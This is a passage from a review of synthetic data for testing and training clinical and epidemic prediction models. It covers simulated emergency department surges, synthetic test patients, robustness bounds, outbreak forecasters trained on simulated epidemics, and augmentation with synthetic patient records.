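| Laboratory tests 10 minutes slower | 6.90 | 83% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 5.6 |
| Laboratory tests 20 minutes slower | 8.39 | 89% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 7.2 |

Across all models and scenarios, recall fell by 0.01 to 0.04 and precision rose by 0.01 to 0.12. The models missed one to five more long-stay patients per 100 visits. The random forest did worst, and its misses rose from 6.6 to 11.2 per 100 visits when arrivals increased by 20 percent.

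Delays grew faster as the department filled up. A 5 percent increase in arrivals added about 23 minutes to the median stay, while going from a 15 percent increase to 20 percent added about 85 minutes.

Chance also matters over a period of only four days. At ordinary load, gradient boosting missed about 2 to 6 long stays per 100 visits in most runs. With 5 percent more arrivals, the range was about 3 to 8, so a hospital that had one such incident might not notice any difference. With 20 percent more arrivals, the range was about 6 to 10.

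### Why precision rose while the model missed more patients

The number of missed patients depends on how common long stays are and on the model's recall:

missed per 100 visits = 100 × share of long stays × (1 − recall)

For gradient boosting at ordinary load, this gives 100 × 0.75 × 0.05, or about 3.8. With 20 percent more arrivals, it gives 100 × 0.87 × 0.09, or about 7.8. The published figures are 4.1 and 8.0, and the differences are due to rounding. If recall had stayed at 0.95, the surge figure would have been about 4.4, so most of the increase comes from lower recall rather than the larger number of long stays.

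The simulated surge doesn't change the information the model receives about each patient, so its predictions don't change either. The published precision and recall imply that it flags about 90 of every 100 patients in both conditions, and from this we can estimate what happens to each group.

| Per 100 visits | Ordinary load | 20% more arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, long stay | 71 | 79 |
| Flagged, short stay | 19 | 11 |
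| Not flagged, long stay | 4 | 8 |
| Not flagged, short stay | 6 | 2 |

Precision rises from 71/90 to 79/90 because crowding keeps more of the patients flagged as "long stay" for over four hours, even though the model's predictions are the same as before.

Recall falls because the additional long stays include many patients who looked like short-stay patients. The surge adds 12 long stays per 100 visits, and the model fails to flag about four of them. At ordinary load, it fails to flag only about four of 75 long stays.

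The change is most serious for the patients the model doesn't flag. About four in ten of them stay longer than four hours at ordinary load, but about eight in ten do in the surge. A nurse who relied on the model during the surge to pick out patients who would leave quickly would usually be wrong.

However, this model wasn't very useful even at ordinary load. Flagging every patient would give a recall of 1, with a precision of 0.75 at ordinary load and 0.87 in the surge. The model's precision is only slightly higher, at 0.79 and 0.88. A rarer outcome, such as a stay of more than 12 hours, would better test whether a useful model stays useful in a surge.

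### What the simulation leaves out

The direction of these results was almost inevitable. If stays get longer but the predictions don't change, precision will rise, and recall will fall unless the model had already flagged nearly all of the additional long-stay patients. Any reasonably good model without information about hospital load would show this pattern, so only the size of the change is new information, and that depends on the simulator's rules.

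Those rules describe a fairly mild surge. The largest increase in arrivals was 20 percent, whereas arrivals doubled in the 2019 dengue outbreak. The simulated hospital also doesn't add staff or space when it gets crowded. Each scenario changes only one thing. Delays grow so quickly at high load that 20 percent more arrivals with 20 percent fewer clinicians could be far worse than the separate results suggest, although Delos Reyes and colleagues expect combined changes to give similar findings.

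The simulated patients also differ from those in most disasters. Earthquakes cause crush injuries and outbreaks cause infections, but every simulated incident uses the usual mix of Boston patients. The results therefore show only the effect of crowding, not how the models would handle unfamiliar illnesses.

The researchers point out that longer stays under heavier load agree with earlier research on crowding. This supports the direction of the effect but not its size, which nobody has checked against a real incident. The researchers did not retrain the models, so the study provides no evidence for stress training.

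### Changing the patients instead of the hospital

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, changed the mix of patients and kept the other relationships in the data fixed. Their method, 3S-Testing, estimates how accurate a finished model would be in a different population:

1. A conditional GAN learns from the ordinary test records.
2. The user chooses a few features that will differ in the new population, such as age, and the program draws values for them from the expected distribution.
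3. The GAN fills in the rest of each record, including the outcome.
4. The user scores the model on these synthetic patients.

Unlike the simulated emergency department, this method has passed a check against real shifts. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to predict death in US prostate cancer patients, then used information on only a few features of UK patients to estimate how accurate the models would be for them. In another, they trained models on COVID-19 patients from southern Brazil and estimated the models' accuracy for patients in the north. The table shows how far the estimates were from the models' true accuracy, averaged over several types of model.

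| How the researchers estimated accuracy | Error, US to UK | Error, southern to northern Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on the original population | 25.8 points | 22.6 points |
| Resampling real records to match the new population | 18.0 points | 14.2 points |
| 3S-Testing | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |

Resampling did worse partly because, like importance weighting, it can depend on very few records. Where records are sparse, 3S-Testing can generate synthetic patients from patterns in the whole dataset.

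This is good evidence that a synthetic test can predict real performance under some shifts. But some individual errors were much larger than the averages, including one of nearly 18 points for a neural network in Brazil. The cancer experiment was also easier than moving a model between countries in practice. The researchers selected patients so that half of each group had died, which removed any difference in death rates. In the full US data, 94 percent of patients survived.

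For surges, the main limitation is the assumption that the rest of the record, including the outcome, still depends on the chosen features in the same way. van Breugel and colleagues explicitly exclude concept shift, so the method would not detect the problem with fever and sepsis described earlier. The estimates were also less accurate when the researchers knew only one feature of the UK population.

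A hospital could still use the method early in an outbreak. If another region published the ages and existing illnesses of its first patients, developers could test their model on a similar population before the disease arrived. They would have to assume that patients with those features have the same risks as before.

The result also depends on the type of generator. In one comparison, the researchers estimated a model's accuracy for different racial groups. For the largest group, the estimate was off by 0.3 points with their chosen GAN and 26 points with a VAE. They recommend training several generators separately to see how much the estimates vary. Wide variation is a warning, but the estimates may agree closely and still be wrong if the generators all share a false assumption.

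### Test patients who are obviously ill

Developers can test whether a model recognises patients who are clearly in danger, which doesn't require them to predict what a surge will look like. Pias and colleagues did this for models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care data. They made most of their test cases by taking five real patients who had healthy vital signs and survived, then moving one or more of the vital signs into a dangerous range. Including a few other kinds of case, they produced 177,507 synthetic patients.

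The models tested were logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, and two neural networks that read the measurements in order. One of these, the channel-wise network, first processes each vital sign separately.

| Model | Recognised, one dangerous vital sign | Recognised, several dangerous vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| Standard neural network | 37.8% | 45.7% |
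| Channel-wise neural network | 22.4% | 69.3% |

These poor results depend on how the researchers labelled the cases. Doctors reviewed only 18. The researchers labelled the rest using published ranges for vital signs, and counted patients who stayed in a dangerous range as deaths. Real patients with dangerous vital signs often survive. A model that correctly predicted a 20 percent risk of death for such a patient would fail this test, because the alert threshold was 22 percent. Some of the cases may also be unrealistic, with one vital sign at an extreme for two days while all the others stay healthy.

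Other failures in the study are convincing even without a known outcome, because the predicted risk moves in the wrong direction. When the researchers raised six vital signs to dangerous levels together, logistic regression lowered its predicted risk in every case. The channel-wise network predicted a 1 percent risk of death for a patient with the lowest possible movement score on a coma scale, and 58 percent for an otherwise identical patient with a better score.

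Pias and colleagues also searched for failures with an algorithm that started with a healthy patient and repeatedly changed the measurements in whatever direction most increased the model's error. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 resulting patients were in serious danger, and the models recognised 44 percent of them on average. A search like this can find weaknesses that tests on randomly generated patients would miss, but it can't show how often patients like these 12 arrive at a hospital.

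The researchers retrained some models with SMOTE and with extra weight on the less common outcome, but the retrained models still missed many of the critical cases.

### What a pass can prove

A single failure reveals a weakness if the patient or situation could really occur and the right answer is clear. A pass is much weaker evidence because it covers only the conditions tested. Running a scenario 1,000 times gives a precise result for that scenario, but doesn't show how the model performs in others.

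To certify that a model is robust, developers need an upper limit on its error across a range of conditions. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, show how to estimate that limit from existing records. The user specifies which features may change, which must keep their usual distribution, and what share of the records to keep. The method then finds the group of that size on which the model performs worst.

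Suppose a model makes errors on 10 percent of patients who have had a certain blood test and 30 percent of those who haven't. Half of each kind of patient gets the test, so the overall error rate is 20 percent. If the user keeps 60 percent of the records, the worst group contains all the untested patients and a fifth of the tested ones:

worst error rate = (50 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.10) / 60 = 16/60, or about 27 percent

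In that group, one patient in six has had the test. The error rate will therefore stay at or below 27 percent as long as at least one in six patients of each kind still gets the test and the error rates for tested and untested patients don't change. If the laboratory closes and nobody gets the test, the error rate rises to 30 percent, but the guarantee doesn't cover a change that large.

Widening the range doesn't always help, because it can include absurd situations. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which doctors order a test for about 27 percent of healthy patients and 73 percent of sick ones. If the worst group is allowed to be small enough, it will represent a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The paper's method instead lets users raise or lower testing for healthy and sick patients together. At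 the lower end of its example range, doctors test about 5 percent of healthy patients and 27 percent of sick ones, which is more believable as a shortage.

Developers should also check whether a method for estimating error works. Ulichney and Coston did this by combining real intensive-care patients' features with simulated outcomes. They wrote the rules for the outcomes, so they knew the true error and could compare their estimates with it. This is a good use of synthetic data even if the simulated outcomes are not medically accurate, because the aim is to test the estimation method and not the clinical model.

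None of these methods can certify a model for conditions that are missing from the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency department records can't reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care. A simulator can create new situations, but a guarantee based on them holds only if the real world follows the simulator's rules.

Passing a synthetic surge test can still support a narrower decision. If a hospital has good evidence that its simulator predicts queues correctly for up to 20 percent more arrivals than usual, a pass in that range is a reason to keep using the clinical model on moderately busy days, but it would not justify using the model in a pandemic.

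### Choosing what to measure

Even a realistic test can miss a failure if it uses the wrong measure. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which emergency patients would need admission, using visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023, using only real records replayed in date order.

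The average AUROC was slightly higher in the later years, at 0.875 compared with 0.860 in the original period. But the average error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42 a day, at a hospital that admitted about 62 emergency patients a day. The original error is optimistic because it comes from the training period, and it is so small that overestimates on some days must have cancelled out underestimates on others. Still, an error of more than seven beds a day matters for planning staff and space, and it was not visible in the AUROC. The worst quarter was early 2022, during the region's first major COVID-19 wave.

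Replays can also imitate a concept shift. Sepsis has had several official definitions since 1991, so researchers can train a model on patients labelled with an old definition and test it on patients labelled with a newer one. This tests the effect of changing a diagnosis's definition, but an outbreak may change the illness itself, which requires different test data.

The results from Perth suggest that a synthetic surge test should compare predicted and actual totals. Delos Reyes and colleagues report only yes-or-no predictions, so their results don't show how well the models' probabilities matched the outcomes. But those probabilities can't change with crowding, so a model that correctly predicted 75 long stays per 100 patients at ordinary load would still predict 75 in the busiest scenario, when 87 occurred.

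A hospital will also act on the predictions, which can change the outcomes. *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* (2026) tests this by putting a prediction model inside a simulated emergency department. The model forecasts the number of people in the waiting room six hours ahead. If it predicts overcrowding, the simulated hospital starts its emergency capacity plan before the department is too full.

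Acting early made crowding less variable and extreme congestion less common. Waiting times and lengths of stay also generally improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. In such a simulation, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if the hospital's early response prevents the predicted crowding. Researchers therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model helped, and have to compare runs with and without the early response.

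## Training outbreak and hospital-load forecasters on simulated data

Several groups have trained forecasting models on simulated outbreaks and then scored them on real ones, including COVID-19. These models predict totals, such as next week's cases in a state, and do not model individual patients. The studies are the best available test of premise 3, that training on synthetic surge data helps in a real surge, but they test it only for predictions of totals.

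### Forecasting COVID-19 without COVID-19 data

Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, asked how well a model trained only on other outbreaks, real or simulated, could have forecast COVID-19. They trained the same type of neural network on four datasets. Each training example was 20 consecutive counts and the four counts that followed.

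| Training data | Time series | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real respiratory diseases other than COVID-19 | 2,167 | 2.1 million |
| Simulated outbreaks, total cases | 36,600 | 8.6 million |
| Simulated outbreaks, cases of each variant | 36,570 | 9.8 million |
| All of the above | 75,337 | 20.6 million |

The real diseases included influenza, mumps, tuberculosis and diphtheria. The trained models forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states and Puerto Rico one to four weeks ahead, from June 2020 to December 2022, without any retraining.

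The simulated outbreaks came from MutAntiGen, an agent-based model in which a virus evolves while people's immunity to it changes. New variants can therefore cause waves that don't follow the seasons. The simulator's original settings represent a type of seasonal influenza. Osthus and colleagues widened them using data on viruses such as measles, dengue and Nipah, then sampled combinations from the whole range. They kept biologically implausible combinations, assuming the network would learn to ignore them. They wanted to simulate so many kinds of outbreak that the next real one would resemble some of them.

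The simulated curves were much smoother than real case counts, so the researchers made 20 imperfect copies of each curve. They sped up the outbreak by varying amounts, added random noise to half of the copies, and sometimes inserted a count that was far too low or too high, as happens when a health department misses a report or publishes a backlog.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers often compare a model's forecast with a persistence forecast, which assumes that every coming week will have as many cases as the latest one. Relative mean absolute error is the model's average absolute error divided by the persistence forecast's. A value of 1 means the two are equally accurate by this measure, and 0.78 means the model's average error is 22 percent smaller.

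A good forecast also gives a range. The weighted interval score (WIS) penalises ranges that are too wide and ranges that miss the actual number. Osthus and colleagues used three ranges, which should contain the actual number 50, 80 and 95 percent of the time:

WIS = [½ × |actual − median| + sum over ranges of (α/2 × width + miss)] / 3.5

Here α is the fraction of actual numbers that should fall outside the range, such as 0.05 for the 95 percent range, and "miss" is how far outside the range the actual number fell. Suppose a model's median forecast is 1,000 cases and the actual number is 1,600.

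| Part of the forecast | Prediction | Penalty for width | Penalty for missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000 | none | 300 |
| 50% range | 800 to 1,300 | 125 | 300 |
| 80% range | 700 to 1,500 | 80 | 100 |
| 95% range | 600 to 1,800 | 30 | 0 |

The penalties add up to 935, so the WIS is 935/3.5, or about 267. A single forecast of 1,000 with no ranges around it would have scored 600. Lower is better, so including ranges to express uncertainty improved the score. Relative WIS is again the model's score divided by the persistence forecast's score.

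### Results by training source

The researchers ran two versions of each of the four trained models. One used a state's total cases, and the other forecast each COVID-19 variant separately and added up the results. All eight versions beat the persistence forecast, with a relative error between 0.78 and 0.93 and a relative WIS between 0.63 and 0.77.

To see how far the rankings depended on chance, Osthus and colleagues recalculated them on 5,000 random resamples of the forecasts.

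| Comparison | Better training data | Share of resamples in which it won |
|---|---|---|
| Real or simulated, reading total cases | Simulated | More than 75% |
| Real or simulated, reading variants | Simulated | Nearly 100% |
| Either source alone or everything together | Everything together | At least 75% in each comparison |

The bottom row includes the comparison that premise 3 depends on, between real data alone and the same data plus synthetic data. Adding synthetic data improved results in at least 75 percent of resamples. Exactly 75 percent would be fairly weak evidence by the usual 95 percent standard, but the evidence is stronger if the actual share is higher.

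The best version had a relative WIS of 0.63 and the worst had 0.77, but this difference overstates the benefit of simulated training data because the best version also used variant counts. Variant counts improved every model, mostly when cases were falling or about to fall. At the peak of New Mexico's Omicron wave in early 2022, the models given total cases predicted little change or a mild decline, while those given variant counts correctly predicted a steep drop. When cases were rising, which is when a hospital most needs a warning, the models given total cases tended to have slightly smaller errors.

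More simulated data didn't help if it didn't match the kind of data the network was given. The network trained on individual variants but given total cases had the largest relative error of the eight, at 0.93.

### Why the simulated outbreaks helped

The simulated data may have produced better results because there were more examples. To check, the researchers retrained the networks on equal numbers of examples, from 2,500 to 10 million where enough data existed. Accuracy improved up to about one million examples and then levelled off. With equal numbers, simulated data still generally beat real data, and the mixture generally beat both.

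Osthus and colleagues therefore propose that the simulations reduced covariate shift. They trained a classifier to tell real series from simulated ones, using 150,000 examples of each and no COVID-19 data. Each input consisted of 20 counts, rescaled so that only the shape of the curve mattered. They then applied the classifier to new examples.

| New examples | Share classified as simulated |
|---|---|
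| Simulated outbreaks | Over 90% |
| Real respiratory diseases other than COVID-19 | Just over 20% |
| COVID-19 | Over 90% |

The classifier labeled COVID-19 as simulated. The researchers also mapped the curves, placing similar ones close together. The older diseases were mostly in the middle, while COVID-19 was mostly around the edge, where many of the simulated outbreaks were. The simulations seem to have covered regions that the historical data missed, and so brought the training data closer to meeting the support condition. This would also explain why the mixture of real and simulated curves worked best, since each covered different regions.

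This explanation is plausible but unproven. A classifier with only two labels must assign one even to a curve that resembles neither group, although the map makes this less of a concern. The classifier also uses only the 20 counts before a forecast, so it can't show whether similar curves continue in similar ways. A more direct test would be to remove the simulated outbreaks that most resemble COVID-19, retrain the network and see whether the advantage disappears.

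### Against the forecasts of the time

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from many teams into an ensemble, whose relative WIS for cases was 0.81 from July 2020 to December 2021. Four of the eight versions in the study by Osthus and colleagues did better than the ensemble. Two of these were trained on all the data, and two only on simulations of the same kind as their input. The versions trained only on real data did not beat the ensemble. All eight versions beat the persistence forecast, which only 7 of 22 models had done in real time.

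However, the new models had an easier task. Osthus and colleagues used the corrected case counts available in September 2023, whereas the Hub's teams had to work with late and faulty reports. Genetic data also arrive with a delay, so the versions that use variant data could not have run in real time. And although the training data contained no COVID-19 cases, the researchers set up the simulations after the pandemic and acknowledge that their knowledge of it may have influenced their choices.

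In an earlier study, *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025) built a library of 18,387 segments from simulated outbreaks. Their method compares the last five weeks of real cases with the library, finds the 4,422 closest matches and takes the median of what happened next in those segments. They tested it on the figures available on each forecast date from August 2020 to March 2023, rather than on figures corrected later. It had a lower average error than about 78 percent of the Hub's models and a better WIS than about 76 percent. The researchers didn't fit the method to real data, but they knew how well it performed on real data while they were developing it.

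The models of Osthus and colleagues have other weaknesses for hospital use. In the comparison with the Hub, their 95 percent ranges contained the actual number only 84 to 88 percent of the time. This was better than the ensemble's 80 percent, but the actual number still fell outside the range two to three times as often as a hospital that planned for the whole range would expect. The simulations also have no day-of-week effects, such as fewer reports at weekends, so the researchers expect the method might fail on daily data.

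The models also need 20 weeks of counts before they can forecast. With counts starting in January 2020, the first forecast would have come around June, after the first wave had filled hospitals in New York. Murph and colleagues' method needs only five weeks of counts.

### Mantis and its simulated training data

Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained Mantis, a much larger forecaster, on more than 400 million simulated days and no real data. The simulated diseases spread between people, through insects or through the environment, and the simulator imitates underreporting and delays. They then tested Mantis on real outbreaks without retraining it. To test it on COVID-19 deaths in US states early in the pandemic, they used the data available at the time where possible.

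| Forecaster | Relative error | Relative WIS | Actual number within 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 91% |
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.67 | 0.63 | 93% |

Mantis essentially tied with the Hub's ensemble, which combined dozens of models that experts had updated every week. That is impressive for a model trained without data from real outbreaks. But the simulator's range deliberately includes COVID-like pandemics, so hindsight is a bigger concern here than in the MutAntiGen study. These scores also can't be compared with those of Osthus and colleagues, because deaths are easier to forecast than cases, and Mantis could use hospital admissions as an early sign of later deaths.

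Dudley and colleagues also trained the same network only on real COVID-19 data, starting with the first few months and adding more over time. Its error was 262 percent higher. This shows that such a large network needs far more data than a new outbreak can supply, but not that simulation is the only solution. UMass-MechBayes, a much smaller model with epidemic equations built in, learned from real COVID-19 data and did almost as well as Mantis.

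The test closest to hospital load used local influenza admissions. Mantis had a relative error of 0.85, while the three other methods had errors between 1.10 and 1.21, worse than persistence. Mantis's dengue forecast for the Brazilian state of Alagoas was less useful because it got the height of the 2004 peak about right but predicted it 18 weeks too early. A hospital that had hired staff for that date would probably have let them go before the patients came.

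*Reservoir* (Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg, 2026) describes the simulator and a public dataset of 500,000 simulated outbreaks. The data include hospital admissions and occupied beds, but the simulator sets no limit on the number of beds. In the simulation, governments can close schools or workplaces, but people don't become more careful on their own as the danger grows. In a real surge, a full hospital may send milder cases home, so admissions can level off while infections keep rising. Reservoir has no examples of this, so a forecaster trained on it may predict the need for beds better than the number of patients a full hospital will admit.

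### Variety in the training outbreaks

If simulation works by covering many possibilities, variety in the training data should matter more than similarity to the target disease. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this with real diseases in *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes*. They sorted 17 diseases into four groups by the similarity of their curves and trained forecasters on equal amounts of data. The average squared error was 0.338 after training on diseases from the target's group, 0.324 after training on the other groups, and 0.309 after training on all four.

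The same paper presents CAPE, a forecaster that first learns from simulations built from randomly combined compartments, such as susceptible, infected, vaccinated and hospitalised people. This stage is called pre-training because a second stage on real data can follow. After pre-training alone, CAPE's average squared error on the 17 diseases, none of which was COVID-19, was 0.161. The error was 0.235 for ARIMA, a standard statistical method and the best of the alternatives trained on each disease. The second stage lowered CAPE's error only slightly, to 0.154.

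In a separate comparison on six diseases, pre-training a basic version on simulations reduced the average error by 47.3 percent, and pre-training on real outbreaks reduced it by 46.2 percent. Neither helped much with influenza, which probably causes more hospital surges than any of the others. Simulations reduced the influenza error from 0.805 to 0.803, and real outbreaks made it slightly worse. Five of the nine alternatives also had a lower squared error on influenza than CAPE trained only on simulations. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor influenza results to sharp seasonal spikes, which are what a hospital would want the model to predict.

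### Methods that won only in simulation

Forecasting models that succeed on simulated outbreaks won't necessarily succeed on real ones, even when the simulator was designed for the same disease. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) generated 324 outbreaks with Covasim, an agent-based model of COVID-19. They varied disease severity, symptom timing and how much people moved around, then used 14 models to forecast the number of patients in hospital.

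The researchers used half of the simulated outbreaks to learn which models to trust at each speed of transmission. The resulting adaptive ensemble was the most accurate on the simulated data, closely followed by the plain median of all 14 forecasts. The median was the most accurate on real COVID-19 data. The adaptive ensemble had probably learned some patterns in Covasim's simulations that did not hold in real hospitals.

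*A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* reports a better result for a similar method, which also learns from simulated outbreaks how much weight to give each model. The method outperformed equal weighting on several real diseases. So the approach can work, but a hospital would need to test any particular version on real outbreaks.

The choice of simulator can also favour one of the models being compared. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) found that a conventional epidemic model outperformed a neural network on simulated epidemics but did worse on a real wave in London. The simulations used the same kind of equations as the conventional model, which probably gave it an advantage. One wave is not enough to show which method is better in general.

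### A waiting-room forecaster trained on simulated counts

Forecasting inside the hospital has had no comparable test. The forecaster in *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?* was trained entirely on data from a simulated emergency department. The researchers based the simulation on 308,196 visits between 2019 and 2023, excluding the COVID-19 period, and used it to generate hourly counts of waiting patients. They then trained a model to predict the count six hours ahead from the previous 48 hours.

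On simulated data, the predictions were off by an average of 2.46 patients and explained about 83 percent of the variation. Plain linear regression was nearly as good, with an average error of 2.62. A team led by Vural, which included two of the same researchers, forecast real waiting-room counts over the same six-hour horizon, and its best forecasts were off by an average of 4.19 patients. The two studies used different inputs and test data, but the gap suggests that a simulated waiting room may be easier to predict than a real one. In the simulation, patients arrive according to fixed probabilities and no wards close unexpectedly.

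The forecaster has therefore not yet been tested on real waiting-room data, from a surge or any other period. The omitted COVID-19 months would make a good first test, because neither the simulation nor the forecaster used data from them. The researchers could compare the forecaster with one trained on real counts from 2019.

### What carries over to bedside models

Outbreak forecasters benefit from a century of research on how diseases spread, and the same basic rules apply to new and old viruses. A simulator can cover many possible case curves by varying a few quantities, such as how many people each patient infects. Murph and colleagues varied that number from about 1.1 to 19.2, a range that covers many known diseases.

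No comparable equations predict how a new virus will affect a patient's oxygen level or blood tests, or which age group it will harm most. A developer can simulate thousands of imaginary diseases, but has much less reason to expect the real one to be among them. The simulations also have to cover more possibilities, because an outbreak forecaster may need only the shape of a curve through 20 numbers, while a bedside model may use dozens of vital signs, test results and diagnoses that can combine in unfamiliar ways.

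An outbreak forecaster can also adapt without retraining, because its input describes the current outbreak. If cases are doubling every week, the recent counts reflect that growth, and the model can use what it learned from simulations of fast-growing outbreaks. A bedside model usually receives only one patient's record, which may look the same in a mild outbreak and a deadly one.

Some of the methods should still be useful at the bedside. Developers can keep real records in the training data, simulate a wide range of surges instead of just one, and imitate how staff record information. Just as Osthus and colleagues added faulty reports to their simulated outbreaks, a generator of patient records could leave out the tests that overworked staff would skip.

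Forecasts could also give bedside models the information about system load that these models often lack. For example, a model that predicts long emergency department stays could take the forecast number of waiting patients as an input.

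## Training patient-level models on synthetic patients and synthetic shifts

Simulated outbreaks have improved forecasts of real ones, but nobody appears to have trained a bedside model on synthetic surge patients and tested it in a real surge against a model trained only on real records. Delos Reyes and colleagues come closest, but they used their synthetic surges only for stress testing.

The existing evidence is indirect. Researchers have added synthetic patients to ordinary training data, built COVID-19 models from synthetic patients, and trained neural networks on artificial datasets whose rules change. An improvement in such a study could come from enlarging a small training set or balancing one in which some kind of patient is rare. Synthetic patients unrelated to a surge could provide both benefits. The case for stress training depends on a further gain from surge content, meaning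 what the records contain about the diseases, measurements and crowding of a surge.

### Gains from more records

Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data*, measured the effect of adding synthetic records when real ones are scarce. They used 13 health datasets, including hospital discharges, intensive-care stays and two sets of COVID-19 records, and kept only 50 or 350 real records from each for training. They then added between 5 and 10,000 synthetic records from seven generators, three of them language models. They always tested on 10,000 other real records from the same dataset, so there was no distribution shift between the real training patients and the test patients, even in the COVID-19 data.

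They compared two prediction models. LightGBM is a tree-based model like XGBoost and learns only from the records it receives. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on a large collection of artificial tables. The table shows how much the added records changed each model's AUROC, averaged over the 13 datasets. LightGBM's results are for records generated by language models.

| Model | Gain with 50 real records | Gain with 350 real records |
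|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| TabPFN | 0.009 | 0.001 |

Only LightGBM's gains were statistically significant, and they shrank by about 90% as the number of real records rose from 50 to 350. The Boston emergency department and Munich surgery models each had more than 100,000 records, so extra volume alone should add almost nothing.

The researchers also added repeated copies of the real records to TabPFN's training data. This worked about as well as adding the best synthetic records, so they concluded that the gains came mainly from the larger sample. That conclusion is weaker for LightGBM because they ran the check only with TabPFN, whose AUROC had barely improved.

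Volume may still explain much of LightGBM's gain. Tree-building software often requires a minimum number of records in each branch, so with 50 records a tree can hardly branch. But with 50 real records, LightGBM's AUROC was 0.021 higher when the synthetic records came from language models rather than other generators. All the generators could supply as many records as the researchers wanted, so volume doesn't explain that difference. The language models may have contributed general knowledge from their earlier training.

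These results are most relevant to the first weeks of an outbreak, when a hospital knows the outcomes of only a few dozen patients with the new disease. Synthetic copies and variations of those patients might help it build a usable first model, although the surge will already have started by then.

### Gains from balancing the groups

Bing and colleagues tested whether their conditional generator, HealthGen, could help with patients who are rare in the training data. They used the records of 34,472 intensive-care patients in Boston. A model used six hours of measurements to predict whether a patient would receive a certain treatment during a four-hour period that began two hours later.

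To see how much information the generator preserved, the researchers first trained the prediction model on synthetic patients alone, using the same number as there were real patients, and tested it on held-out real patients.

| Treatment to predict | AUROC, trained on real patients | AUROC, trained on synthetic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.809 | 0.769 |
| Drugs that raise blood pressure | 0.801 | 0.722 |
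| Colloid fluids | 0.751 | 0.664 |
| Crystalloid fluids | 0.613 | 0.574 |
| Non-invasive ventilation | 0.634 | 0.567 |

Training on synthetic patients gave worse results than training on real ones in every comparison, by 0.04 to 0.09. HealthGen outperformed the other three generators tested, but a hospital that has real records shouldn't replace them with synthetic ones.

Adding synthetic patients to the real ones was more successful. The researchers generated extra patients from the smaller insurance groups until every group was the same size. When predicting which patients would need colloid fluids, the model trained only on real data had ranked government-insured patients worse than chance. Adding the synthetic patients significantly improved AUROC for that group and for self-paying patients, without making it worse for any other group, and overall AUROC also rose. Predictions of which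 patients would need blood-pressure drugs improved for the same two groups.

Volume alone probably doesn't explain this. When the researchers added the same total number of patients from the other generators, which can't target a group, accuracy improved less for government-insured patients or fell for another group. But those generators also produced less realistic patients, so the comparison can't separate the effect of balancing the groups from the effect of better synthetic data. Duplicating the real government-insured patients would have been a useful control. Very few government-insured patients received colloid fluids, so a handful of patients could change the group's score considerably.

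Bing and colleagues found that balancing helped only when one group had clearly worse predictions than the rest and other groups had good enough predictions for the model to learn from. In a surge, the equivalent group would be a familiar but uncommon kind of patient, such as people with severe influenza on a crowded day. The test patients came from the same hospital and years as the training patients, so the study doesn't show whether the gain would persist under a distribution shift. The researchers also don't expect HealthGen to generate patients very different from those it learned from.

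### Synthetic patients with COVID-19

The precisionFDA COVID-19 challenge is the closest precedent for producing synthetic patients with a new disease at short notice. *Synthetic Health Data Can Augment Community Research Efforts* (Prasanna, Jing and colleagues, 2023) describes this contest, in which the US Food and Drug Administration and the Veterans Health Administration gave outside teams synthetic records of 147,451 patients. It began in June 2020, when the disease was about six months old. The records came from Synthea, which generates patients using rules drawn from health statistics and clinical guidelines and needs no real patient records.

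Twenty-one teams trained models on 80 percent of the synthetic patients, and the organisers tested them on the rest. The models predicted deaths and the need for a ventilator better than chance, but not who had COVID-19. Their average AUROC for infection was 0.516, so the records probably contained very little information about who was infected.

The three best teams later rebuilt their models on three datasets: Synthea patients, patients generated by a GAN trained on veterans' records, and real veterans with records from 2020. The table shows the three teams' average AUROC.

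| Data used for both training and testing | Patients | Death | Need for a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthea | 75,417 | 0.825 | 0.783 |
| GAN trained on veterans' records | 50,019 | 0.811 | 0.757 |
| Real veterans | 72,373 | 0.760 | 0.731 |

The synthetic patients were easier to predict than the real ones. But each model was trained and tested on the same kind of data, and Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the synthetic-trained models on real patients. The challenge therefore doesn't show whether the synthetic records would have helped with predictions for real veterans. It also had no distribution shift in any of its final tests.

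Models trained on Synthea patients may perform poorly on real veterans because the two groups differ. About half of the Synthea patients were women, compared with 5 percent of the veterans. The Synthea data recorded a need for a ventilator in 3,961 patients but days in hospital for only 111. Among the veterans, the figures were 3,164 and 15,126. A model of bed use trained on the Synthea records would have learned that even very ill patients rarely occupy a bed.

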